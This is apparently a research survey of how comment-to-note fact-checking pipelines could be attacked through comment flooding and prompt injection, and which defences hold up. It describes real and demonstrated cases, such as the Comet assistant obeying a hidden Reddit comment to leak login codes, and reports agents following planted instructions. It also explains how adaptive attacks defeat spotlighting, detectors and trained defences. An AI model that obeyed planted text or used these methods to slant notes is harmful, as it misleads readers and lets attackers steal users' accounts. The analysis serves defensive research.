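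Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies of the same text than after three, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. An attacker who pasted the same text repeatedly might therefore waste some effort, and could avoid this by having a language model reword each copy.

The apparent number of sources also affected whether models accepted a claim. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, and phi4 accepted 62% instead of 90%. The summarising model in Commenotes is not given the name of each commenter, so it cannot distinguish similar comments by three people from three comments by one person. It would also have no equivalent of the label that made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every claim.

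But the label also made even Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every true claim that carried it. The model gave less weight to three labelled copies than to a single unlabelled report, so it seems to have treated the label as a warning instead of counting the three copies as one source.

The models' prior knowledge partly protected them. When the claims contradicted facts the models knew, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of the claims with no report, 16% after three copies of a report and 31% after three differently worded versions. This protection would be weaker for breaking news.

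Other research suggests that repetition can outweigh the quality of a source. Metales and colleagues cite 2026 work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred information from institutions until the prompt repeated a less credible source's claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim more often when the prompt described its source as historically accurate. Honest users with good records might therefore count for more in a pipeline that showed the model each commenter's record. Commenotes doesn't show these records, so the model can judge comments only by their wording and number.

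*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect varies between models in simulated social media, so a result on one model may not hold for its successor. Flooding is also not essential, since *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that a single well-refined piece of false evidence could shift a model's beliefs, and that each further piece had a smaller effect than the last.

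### Would the note follow the flood, hedge or decline?

The effect of flooding probably depends on whether the prompt also includes replies that contradict the flood. When the post is true, it often includes none, because the filter stage discards replies that defend the post. This resembles the tests in which all the evidence supported one side, so the note would probably agree with the flood.

Repeating a false claim also makes a cautious note less likely. Metales and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with "unsure" as a permitted answer. After one report, phi4 answered "unsure" for 68% of the false claims. After three copies, it did so for 4% and called the other 96% true. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" for 89% after one report, 41% after three copies and none after three different wordings. A careful model might therefore write a tentative note after one planted comment but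 a confident one after a few reworded copies.

When a post is false, honest corrections compete with the flood. Suppose a post uses an old photograph of a fire, and ten people correctly say that it was taken in Greece in 2018. An attacker adds 40 comments saying that the photograph is recent and the post only names the wrong town. Both groups dispute the post, so both can pass the filter. The model might report the more common correction, the more specific one or both.

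Models can usually recognise such a conflict. In Naphade's tests, they detected contradictions between passages more than 89% of the time, but they were worse at identifying each passage's position when nearly all the passages agreed, as they would in a flooded thread. Even when a model recognises a conflict, it may not answer cautiously. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models given both correct and conflicting evidence were more confident and more accurate than models given no evidence. The higher accuracy suggests that the models often followed the correct evidence, perhaps because it agreed with what they had already learned.

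The Commenotes prompt favours a definite correction because it assumes an error and offers no option for conflicting evidence. Since the note is not allowed to mention the comments, the model cannot easily explain that most replies support one account and a few support another. If it hedged, the result might be a vague statement that the photograph's origin is disputed, which could be enough for an attacker who wanted to protect the post.

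Asking the model which comments shaped its note would not reliably reveal the flooding. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage had most influenced its answer, it named the right one on only 26% of the questions.

A refusal is the least likely result of flooding alone, because planted comments give the model more material for a note. Zhang and colleagues saw occasional refusals but did not link them to disagreement among the comments. X's Community Writer, which does its own research, has more freedom to decline to write a note. Repeated claims in the replies would affect it only if they appeared in its searches or influenced which posts it received.

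## Have such attacks been tried on systems that read comments?

Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt injection or comment flooding against a comment-to-note pipeline, and there is no confirmed report of such an attack on a live platform. The nearest evidence comes from other systems that read what strangers post, and most of it is demonstrations by researchers. Reports of real attackers are rarer, and few show that the attack worked.

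### Commenotes and X's note writers

Attackers have had no chance to target Commenotes, because Zhang and colleagues ran it in a controlled study and did not deploy it on X. They also did not measure how often it would write a note for a post that needed none, or whether it would amplify early comments that turned out to be wrong.

X's Community Writer is a much larger target, but Miller and colleagues report no test of it against planted instructions or coordinated posts. Other AI note writers also operate on X. Of the 65 accounts that began X's admission process, 32 published notes, and 19 were still active in mid-2026.

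Outsiders could run their own test because X has released the Community Writer's code and the prompts for its writing models and checks. An attacker could use the same material to rehearse. Both would need access to the version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data, or would have to substitute another model.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running a program that drafts notes on US election rumours. She approves each note before raters see it. The difficulties she describes come from ordinary websites. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors, so the program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already said. During that wait, the program would find few genuine pages to compare with a planted one.

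### Grok and other people's posts

Researchers and criminals have used posts on X to influence Grok. Their results are relevant to note writing because the Community Writer runs on Grok and searches X for evidence. Grok 4 was also the most successful summarising model in the Commenotes user study.

In December 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* demonstrated prompt injection through other users' posts, images and PDF files. It also covered conditional injections, which take effect only in certain circumstances and can give false information to chosen users. Simon Willison's commentary of the same name pointed out that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which a conditional injection could refer to. Embrace The Red had reported the problems to xAI, which closed all the reports as "Informational".

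Grok 3 had a similar weakness when it searched X for posts relevant to a question. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a harmless trick in which the user Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction together with a made-up keyword. When someone later used the keyword in a question, Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI product. An attacker using this method doesn't need to reply to the post that Grok is checking. But the made-up keyword made Stelzer's post easy to find, whereas a planted post about a major news event would compete with thousands of others in the search results.

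Criminals have succeeded with a simpler method. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, describes attackers who put malicious links in the metadata of videos on X and got Grok to repeat them in its answers. The links led to malware and to forms that steal passwords. Of the real attacks that worked, this is the closest to an attack on a model that writes fact-checks, because a model on X published material that an attacker had placed in a post. WeLiveSecurity discusses it as prompt injection, but a link without an instruction is closer to a content attack, since Grok gave a bad answer to the question it was asked. In a community note, such a link would also have to pass the rating gate.

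Some well-known examples of Grok saying false things are weaker evidence. Guardio, another security company, got it to state that Elon Musk was the US president by typing an instruction into the chat box. Because Guardio gave the instruction as the user, the example doesn't show that a stranger's comment could do the same.

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

The clearest demonstration of a comment taking control of a summariser involved Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read web pages and act for the user on other sites. Chaikin and Sahib published the attack in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Both worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

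They put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it, the assistant followed the comment's instructions instead. It found the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted both the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

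The attack worked because Comet gave the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Commenotes has much the same weakness, but its summarising model has no access to accounts or a browser, so an injection could only change the note. The comment would also have to get through the filter stage, and replies on X have no spoiler tags to hide text behind.

Perplexity found the flaw hard to fix. Brave reported it on July 25. Two days later Perplexity made a first repair, which failed a retest the next day. On August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, but after publishing their account on August 20, Chaikin and Sahib found that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the flaw.

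A separate audit, done for Perplexity before it released the browser more widely, produced similar results. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that each sent a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary. The attacker controlled the whole page in those tests, so they are more relevant to a note writer that opens links than to one that reads replies.

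### Planted recommendations in forums

Forum comments can carry content attacks too. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied programs that run many web searches and write a report with sources. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. A few of these pages came up repeatedly, so a single comment on one of them could reach people who had asked quite different questions.

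In one example, the researchers added 12 words recommending an invented restaurant to a search result for a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The resulting report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. Across their tests, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the promoted item when the search returned one altered result, and 30% to 53% did when the program read a full thread in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words.

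These were laboratory results. The researchers altered search results before the program received them and posted nothing on Reddit. They could not fully test the commercial services from OpenAI and Google, because those services search on the companies' own servers, where the researchers could not intercept the results. Outsiders would also have trouble testing X's note writers, because a realistic attack would put false material in front of real users.

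After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with content meant to manipulate AI answers. One, a Reddit forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation practices. These accounts are evidence of attempts, but moderators can't see whether the content influenced AI answers elsewhere. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers ran 460 questions about supplements through their simulation. With one altered page, the simulation's reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

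### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what people post when they expect models to read it. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days. Pattern-matching software flagged 15,915 attacks. About 590 (3.7%) were prompt injections, and 61.5% were attempts to inject commands for programming interfaces. Most of the rest were social engineering, such as philosophical appeals urging agents to free themselves from human control.

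How common injection seems depends on how researchers count it. The 590 flagged cases are about 0.1% of all the posts and comments. A second scan of the same data for attempts to manipulate agents, including commands to ignore earlier instructions, found 5,105, or about 1.1%. An early report, *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, put the share at 2.6% of the posts it examined. The categories are also loose. One of the examples of prompt injection in *Agents in the Wild* is a post that explains a flaw in the site's voting system and includes code to exploit it.

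These percentages don't measure how many people were attacking, and one person can produce most of the hostile text that a platform's models read. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to a single malicious actor.

It is harder to tell how often the agents obeyed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9% of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive. These figures cover every type of attack, and an agent that agrees in a reply may not have done what the post asked. A researcher at the security company Tenable, who joined the site posing as a bot, saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in large numbers.

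A live experiment gives firmer evidence that posts could direct some agents. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of another security company, ran a campaign on Moltbook to get agents to visit a website the researchers controlled. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries did so within a week. Zenity Labs counted only visits from agents that followed the links in its posts. Opening a link is fairly ordinary for an agent, though, so the result doesn't mean that the same agents would have written something false on request.

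### Court filings and academic papers

People have also hidden instructions in documents they expect an AI system to summarise or judge. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported in August on a filing with hidden text that told any AI model reading it to side with the person who filed it. Strange white spaces revealed the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, then hid more instructions, according to *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026).

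The trick could only have worked if somebody had given the document to a model and relied on its summary. Masnick quotes a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, who had warned a year earlier that one side could address the court's software without the judge seeing it, because a summarising tool reads all the text in a file, including white text on a white background. When lawyers tried this on several models, some pointed out the hidden text, but others did not.

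Academics had already tried something similar on peer reviewers who use AI. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers released before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, written in white text or in type too small to read, asked AI reviewers for favourable reviews. One of the researchers involved defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. The hidden text shows that researchers tried to influence a model, but not that any paper got a better review.

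### Floods of fake comments

The best-documented comment flood predates language models that could write convincing comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

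Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many using real people's names without permission. About 9.3 million comments opposing repeal used invented identities, and a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software. Anyone counting the comments would have seen two large and fairly even camps, although most of the comments were fake.

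The flood of comments entered the official record, but it is doubtful that it affected the decision, since the commission's chairman had announced the plan before most of the comments arrived. A flood can influence the result more directly in a pipeline that turns comments into notes.

Repeated wording helped investigators spot many of the fakes, but language models can word each comment differently. In a secret experiment that ended in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The forum's moderators learned of it when the researchers told them. The experiment is evidence that AI-written comments can pass unnoticed among real ones. But the comments were spread over months and many discussions, so it didn't test what happens when they fill a single thread.

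Moltbook had floods as well as injections. In the largest operation that Zhang, Mei and colleagues found, agents using 136 names posted the same text for creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times. They found signs of coordination, such as duplicate text or similar names, in 13.7% of the agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each (Fortune, 2026). X is harder to fill with accounts than a site designed for bots, but an attacker would need only a few dozen replies to match the number of honest fact-checking comments on an average post.

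### Why a successful attack might go unseen

Most known cases came to light because the attackers were careless or researchers wanted publicity. A false note doesn't have to contain anything as conspicuous as the odd gaps in the court filing.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note from October 2025 that wrongly dated a current MSNBC video of protests in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. CJR does not attribute the error to an attack, but readers could not have told from the note alone whether somebody had planted the false date for a note writer to find.

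Much of the evidence also disappears or never becomes public. Raters never see the drafts that the Community Writer's checks reject, so an attack that only prevented a correction might leave nothing to examine except a post without a note. An attacker could also delete their own replies on X once the model had read them, and then nobody could connect the note to the comment that caused it unless the operator had kept a copy of the prompt.

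## Which defences against planted instructions have been tested?

An attack on a note may leave no trace, so a pipeline would ideally stop planted instructions before a draft reaches raters. Researchers have tested several ways to do this on tasks such as summarising documents, shopping online and answering questions. None of these tests used a comment-to-note pipeline, so the results don't show how well the methods would protect a note.

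### Marking comments as data

The simplest defence is a reminder in the prompt not to follow instructions in the text. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and the reminder made almost no difference.

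Another tested defence, spotlighting, changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Putting special symbols before and after each document halved the attack success rate. Replacing every space with a symbol, so that "this photo is old" becomes "this^photo^is^old", reduced it to 3.1%. Converting the whole document into base64, a standard code that capable models can read, reduced it to zero.

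Replacing the spaces did not make GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at four other language tasks, but encoding the text did. GPT-4 handled most encoded text well. Both models are from 2023. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole response, so a summary that left out a fact because of a planted instruction would have counted as a failed attack.

An attacker who knows which symbols mark the end of the comments can type them in a reply. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against fixed markers and suggest a new random one for each request. A marker of five characters drawn from a set of 30 has about 24 million possible values, so guessing it isn't practical.

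Software can also replace the characters that attackers use to imitate the structure of a prompt. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested this on injections in several formats. With GPT-4o mini, replacing the characters reduced the success rate from 56% to 12% for injections that imitated one chat format and from 94% to 75% for those that used XML-style tags. The rate stayed at 88% for injections formatted with Markdown, whose symbols the software did not replace, and went from 88% to 90% for plain commands.

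The reason spotlighting works is not entirely clear. In tests on Google's models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting's markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, spotlighting might be less effective against a request without a typical trigger phrase, such as a polite suggestion to call a photograph's date unclear.

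Another method, the sandwich defence, repeats the task after the untrusted text so that the model reads the real instructions last. The Commenotes prompt already has some of this structure, because its closing instructions follow the comments. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and the sandwich defence on AI agents. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that could adapt succeeded more often.

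### Screening each comment with a detector

A detector is a classifier that labels text as safe or as a likely injection before the main model reads it. Its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because nearly all comments are harmless. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, and compared it with earlier detectors on about 24,000 new examples. They adjusted each detector to the same false alarm rates.

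The table's first three columns of figures give the share of attacks each detector caught. The last two apply the false alarm rate to a thread of 277 honest comments, assuming that false alarms are independent. In the Commenotes data, 277 is the average number of comments in a post's first two hours.

| False alarm rate | PromptShield | InjecGuard | PromptGuard | Honest comments flagged | Chance of at least one false alarm |
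|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 16.3% | 12.4% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.1 | 13% |

The harm from a 1% false alarm rate depends on what the pipeline does after an alarm. If it removes only the flagged comments, it loses about three of the 277 comments on an average post. Since 24 of those comments are fact-checks, it would lose a fact-check on about one post in four. If it refuses to write a note whenever the detector flags any comment, it would reject 94% of threads that contain no attack. Screening only the 50 or so comments that pass the filter stage would reduce this to about 40%.

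Refusing to write a note would also help an attacker who wants to prevent a correction. One obvious injection under the post would set off the detector and stop the note.

Having a person review the alarms isn't practical at this rate either. If one thread in a thousand contained a single injection, a thousand threads would produce about 2,770 false alarms and one real one. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 277, but the detector would then miss a third of the attacks.

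The false alarm rate on comments could be higher than the one chosen in testing. The test data consisted of chatbot questions and tasks given to language models, whereas people who dispute a post often write commands, such as "look at the date" or "ignore the caption". Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge they should not have done, so the reported rates may be somewhat better than the real ones. They did not test optimised attacks.

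The detection rate of PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, depended heavily on the test data. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. In this comparison, it caught 12.8% at about the same false alarm rate.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the summarising model to ignore planted instructions. StruQ, an early method, puts the developer's instructions and the untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt, marked with reserved symbols. A filter removes those symbols from the data so that an attacker cannot imitate them. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer does not follow it.

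SecAlign keeps the separation and the filter but changes the training. It uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer responses that follow the trusted instruction over those that follow the planted one (*May I have your Attention?*, 2025). Both methods reduced the success of handwritten attacks to nearly zero in their original tests.

StruQ and SecAlign differed more against attacks optimised by an algorithm. In *SecAlign* (2024), these attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time in two tests on undefended models, and less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reported much higher attack success rates with the same optimisation method, above 80% against StruQ on both sets of tasks and 72% against SecAlign on one of them. The StruQ training also made the model less useful.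 Its answers won only 36.4% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would have been a tie.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) extends the method to larger and newer models with less loss of ability. The table shows its results against fixed attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AlpacaFarm | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success, SEP | 98.9% | 6.4% |
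| Attack success, TaskTracker | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% |

An operator can train an open-weight summarising model this way, but depends mostly on the developer for a proprietary model such as GPT-4o. The prompt also has to put the comments in the part reserved for data. The Commenotes prompt instead instructs the model to treat them as its own thoughts, which could make the training less effective.

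The training also targets only commands, so it would not protect the model from content attacks.

### Checking the output

A pipeline can also check the draft after the model has written it. In *AgentWatcher* (2026), a second language model receives the task, the untrusted text and the first model's response. It checks whether the text contains an injection and, if so, identifies the planted instruction. Including the response can help because a strange result may reveal which sentence caused it.

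The rules for this monitor would need changing for comments. One version of them treats text as an injection if it explicitly calls attention to particular information or sends the user to an outside source, and a good fact-checking comment often does both. The monitor also reads the untrusted text, so a comment could contain instructions for the monitor.

Slanted notes are harder to catch than strange ones. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found that a check for explicit "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly every successful attack on summaries. Rules about links have a similar gap. The Supernotes system discards any draft containing a link that was not in the original notes. In a comment-to-note pipeline, the same rule would catch links the model invented but miss links an attacker had put in a comment.

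Asking the model to check its own evidence isn't enough either. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that answered questions from documents that included planted falsehoods. Telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information reduced the share of questions on which it endorsed the false claim from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes endorsed the false claim even after noting contradictions in its written reasoning. A check may therefore need to be able to block a draft, not just add a warning for the same model to consider.

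### Why results against fixed attacks can mislead

Most of the low success rates above come from fixed attacks, which researchers chose without trying to beat the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack and can revise it after each failure.

Suppose a defence stops 99% of the wordings an attacker might use. A test that tries each wording once would give an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker who can test 300 different wordings in private has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, if their results are independent. The attacker then posts only that one. Feedback from each failure can make the search faster than trying wordings at random.

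Training on known attacks can widen the gap between a defence's test results and its performance against new attacks. A model or detector may learn the typical features of the known attacks without learning to recognise planted instructions in general, and a fixed test with similar attacks will not reveal the difference. Hines and colleagues noticed this problem in 2024. They reduced the attack success rate to below 5% by adding examples of injections to the prompt, but distrusted the result because their examples and test attacks used the same known techniques.

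Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences, at least eight of which were designed to stop prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12. The table shows the success rates of the adaptive attacks against several of the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
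| Sandwich defence | Repeats the task after the text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions in two runs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. More than 500 people also took part as attackers in a competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

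Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also gave the attackers a great deal of computing power and, in attacks on detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking a comment-to-note pipeline would usually have less feedback. Their text would also have to fit in a reply, pass the filter stage and avoid attracting attention from other users. However, they could practise on a copy of the pipeline if the prompt, the detector and the summarising model were all public.

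*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing defences and compares eight of them under the same conditions, on 13 sets of tasks that included summarising. The planted instructions had practical aims, such as adding a phishing link or an advertisement. The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

The table gives average results for a fixed attack that combines several known techniques and for an adaptive attack. The last column covers MultiNews, the task most like summarising comments, in which the model summarises several news articles at once. The task score measures how well the model performed the task with no attack, from 0 to 1.

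| Defence | Task score without an attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 86% | 100% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 7% | 21% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 58% | 68% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 45% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 92% | 99% |
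| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% | 82% |

PISanitizer, which removes suspected instructions from the text, looked best under the fixed attack because it stopped nearly every attempt without making the model worse at its task. Under the adaptive attack, it was little better than no defence. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but it rejected so many harmless inputs that the model could do little of its work. SecAlign++ offered the best compromise of the eight defences, although the fixed attack still succeeded 37% of the time on MultiNews, compared with an average of 7%.

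Geng and colleagues also tested larger models without any added defence on a question-answering task. Simply planting the instruction worked 31% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% on GPT-5 and 83% on Gemini 3 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

The defences did worst when the planted text served the attacker's purpose through false information rather than a command. Such text succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 58% with SecAlign++, 67% with PISanitizer and 81% with PIGuard. In a comment thread, an attacker whose commands fail can therefore post a false correction instead, which these defences were not built to recognise.

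### Reading each comment alone

Isolation keeps the model that makes decisions from reading any untrusted text, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. A separate model reads the text and reports what it found in a restricted format. Even if a comment takes complete control of that model, the model can pass on only what the format allows.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for a system that summarises product reviews. A model reads each review separately and fills in fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A second step combines the results. A malicious review can still make its own product look good in every category, as a favourable review without an injection could, but it cannot change how the system reads any other review.

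Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a similar design. The reader could return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can hold a sentence. They also limited the length of lists so that nobody could use one to encode a message. For a shopping agent, the reader scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was. The agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews.

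| Task | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, isolated | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Isolation did not reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where scores and time slots held the information the agent needed. It reduced the number of successful repairs in bug fixing by a third, because bug reports explain problems in ordinary language that does not fit into fixed fields. Writing a note is probably more like bug fixing, since the explanation is often the useful part of a comment.

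Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, extended the idea to agents that use websites. Their system hides comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a page. The agent can ask a separate model about a hidden part, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the injections in their test succeeded. The median cost of a task rose by between 5% and 84%, depending on the agent and the type of task.

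The agent still couldn't answer some simple questions, such as what new feature a user had requested. Nikolić and colleagues solved this by letting the separate model return text if a person approved it first. With this change, the agent completed as many tasks as an undefended one.

### Isolation in a comment-to-note pipeline

The earlier post claimed that a bridge collapsed yesterday and showed a photograph from a demolition in 2007. In an isolated pipeline, a reader model would receive one comment on the post at a time and fill in a form. One field might give the disputed part of the post, chosen from options such as the photograph, the date, the place or a quotation. Others might give the type of error, the correct year and a source from a list of known organisations. For an honest comment, the form might read "photograph", "old image", 2007 and "none". The summarising model would write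 the note from these forms without seeing any comments.

Suppose someone disputes the photograph in another reply and asks the model to describe its date as unclear. The request isn't passed on because the form has no field for it. A faked ending fails for the same reason. If an attacker splits an instruction across three replies, the parts are never combined because the reader is given only one reply at a time.

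The form also loses useful information. None of its fields can hold the city's statement that the bridge is open, or the explanation that lightning in a video came from a thunderstorm. A free-text field for the disputed claim or the reason would keep this information, but a reader under an attacker's control could copy an instruction into it. The table compares the two designs, assuming the attacker controls everything the reader returns for the planted comment.

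| What an attacker plants | Fixed fields only | With a free-text field |
|---|---|---|
| A command to the summarising model | Stopped | Can pass |
| A faked end to the comments | Stopped | Can pass |
| An instruction split across several comments | Stopped | The parts can meet in the final prompt |
| A request to ignore other people's evidence | Stopped | Can pass |
| A false year | Passes | Passes |
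| A link to the attacker's site | Stopped if the source must be on a list | Can pass |

A short limit on the free-text field would exclude long optimised strings but not a brief command. The pipeline could also keep the text out of the summarising model's input. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the trusted model handles only a label that stands in for the untrusted text. The summarising model could write "The photograph is old because" followed by the label, and ordinary software would replace the label with the text. This would protect the model, but it would put the attacker's words directly into the note.

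Rewriting documents as structured claims does not remove the false ones. Yu and colleagues had one model turn documents into cards, each with a single claim and its source, so that the model writing the answer never saw the original text. An auditing step then compared the cards and rejected claims that had little support from other documents but a large effect on the answer. In one test, the complete system endorsed planted falsehoods on 6% of questions, and the rate rose to 41% when they removed the audit but kept the cards.

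When several planted documents supported one another, the attack got past the audit and through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Even without an attack, the system declined to answer 40% of questions because it found too little support. A pipeline with the same rule might reject an important correction that only one person had posted. Yu and colleagues tested false evidence, not commands, so their results do not show how often an instruction could pass through a card.

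The post also needs to be isolated, because its author may be the attacker. Giving the model only a form that describes the post would block this attack, but the model would then have less information about the claim it is meant to correct.

Isolation would take more computing, though probably not an impractical amount. If the instructions and the post came to 300 tokens, reading 50 average-length comments separately would take about 16,600 tokens, compared with 1,900 in a single prompt.

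Because the reader processes each comment separately, a planted comment can change only its own form. Nikolić and colleagues point out that to distort a total, an attacker must therefore control a large share of its inputs. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would need about 27 planted comments to match the honest ones on an average post, instead of a single injection, though one could still be enough on a post with few comments.

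### Limiting what the model can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that a model be unable to take any harmful action once it has read untrusted text. A note writer can follow most of this advice easily, since it doesn't need to send messages, move money or log in to anyone's account.

The rest of the advice is harder to follow, because the attacker wants to change the note itself. Much of the research on isolation aims to protect an agent's actions and treats false values as a separate problem. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent deception, and Nikolić and colleagues write that a single wrong value usually makes an agent less useful without breaching its security. But an attacker targeting a fact-check may need only one wrong value, such as a false year in the correct field.

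## Which defences against flooding and false evidence have been tested?

Reading each comment separately stops one comment from controlling the rest, but many false comments can still outweigh the honest ones. A pipeline therefore needs a way to weight comments. In the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest several methods, none of which they tested. Software could rewrite comments as plain claims, check the sources they cite, give more weight to accounts with a record of accuracy, and analyse timing to find coordinated accounts. It could also look for agreement between people who usually disagree, as the Community Notes algorithm does.

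Other researchers have tested coordination detection on real replies. Most evidence on the remaining methods comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using passages found by a search. These passages play much the same role as comments in a pipeline but are usually harder to plant.

### Merging comments that say the same thing

The simplest defence against repetition is to count repeated comments once. Exact copies are easy to find. Software can find reworded copies by turning each comment into numbers that represent its meaning and grouping comments whose numbers are close. For example, "This photo is from 2007" and "that picture was taken in 2007" would form one group, and the summarising model would receive only one of them. Rewriting each comment as a plain claim first, which researchers call claim normalisation, might make such matches easier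 to find.

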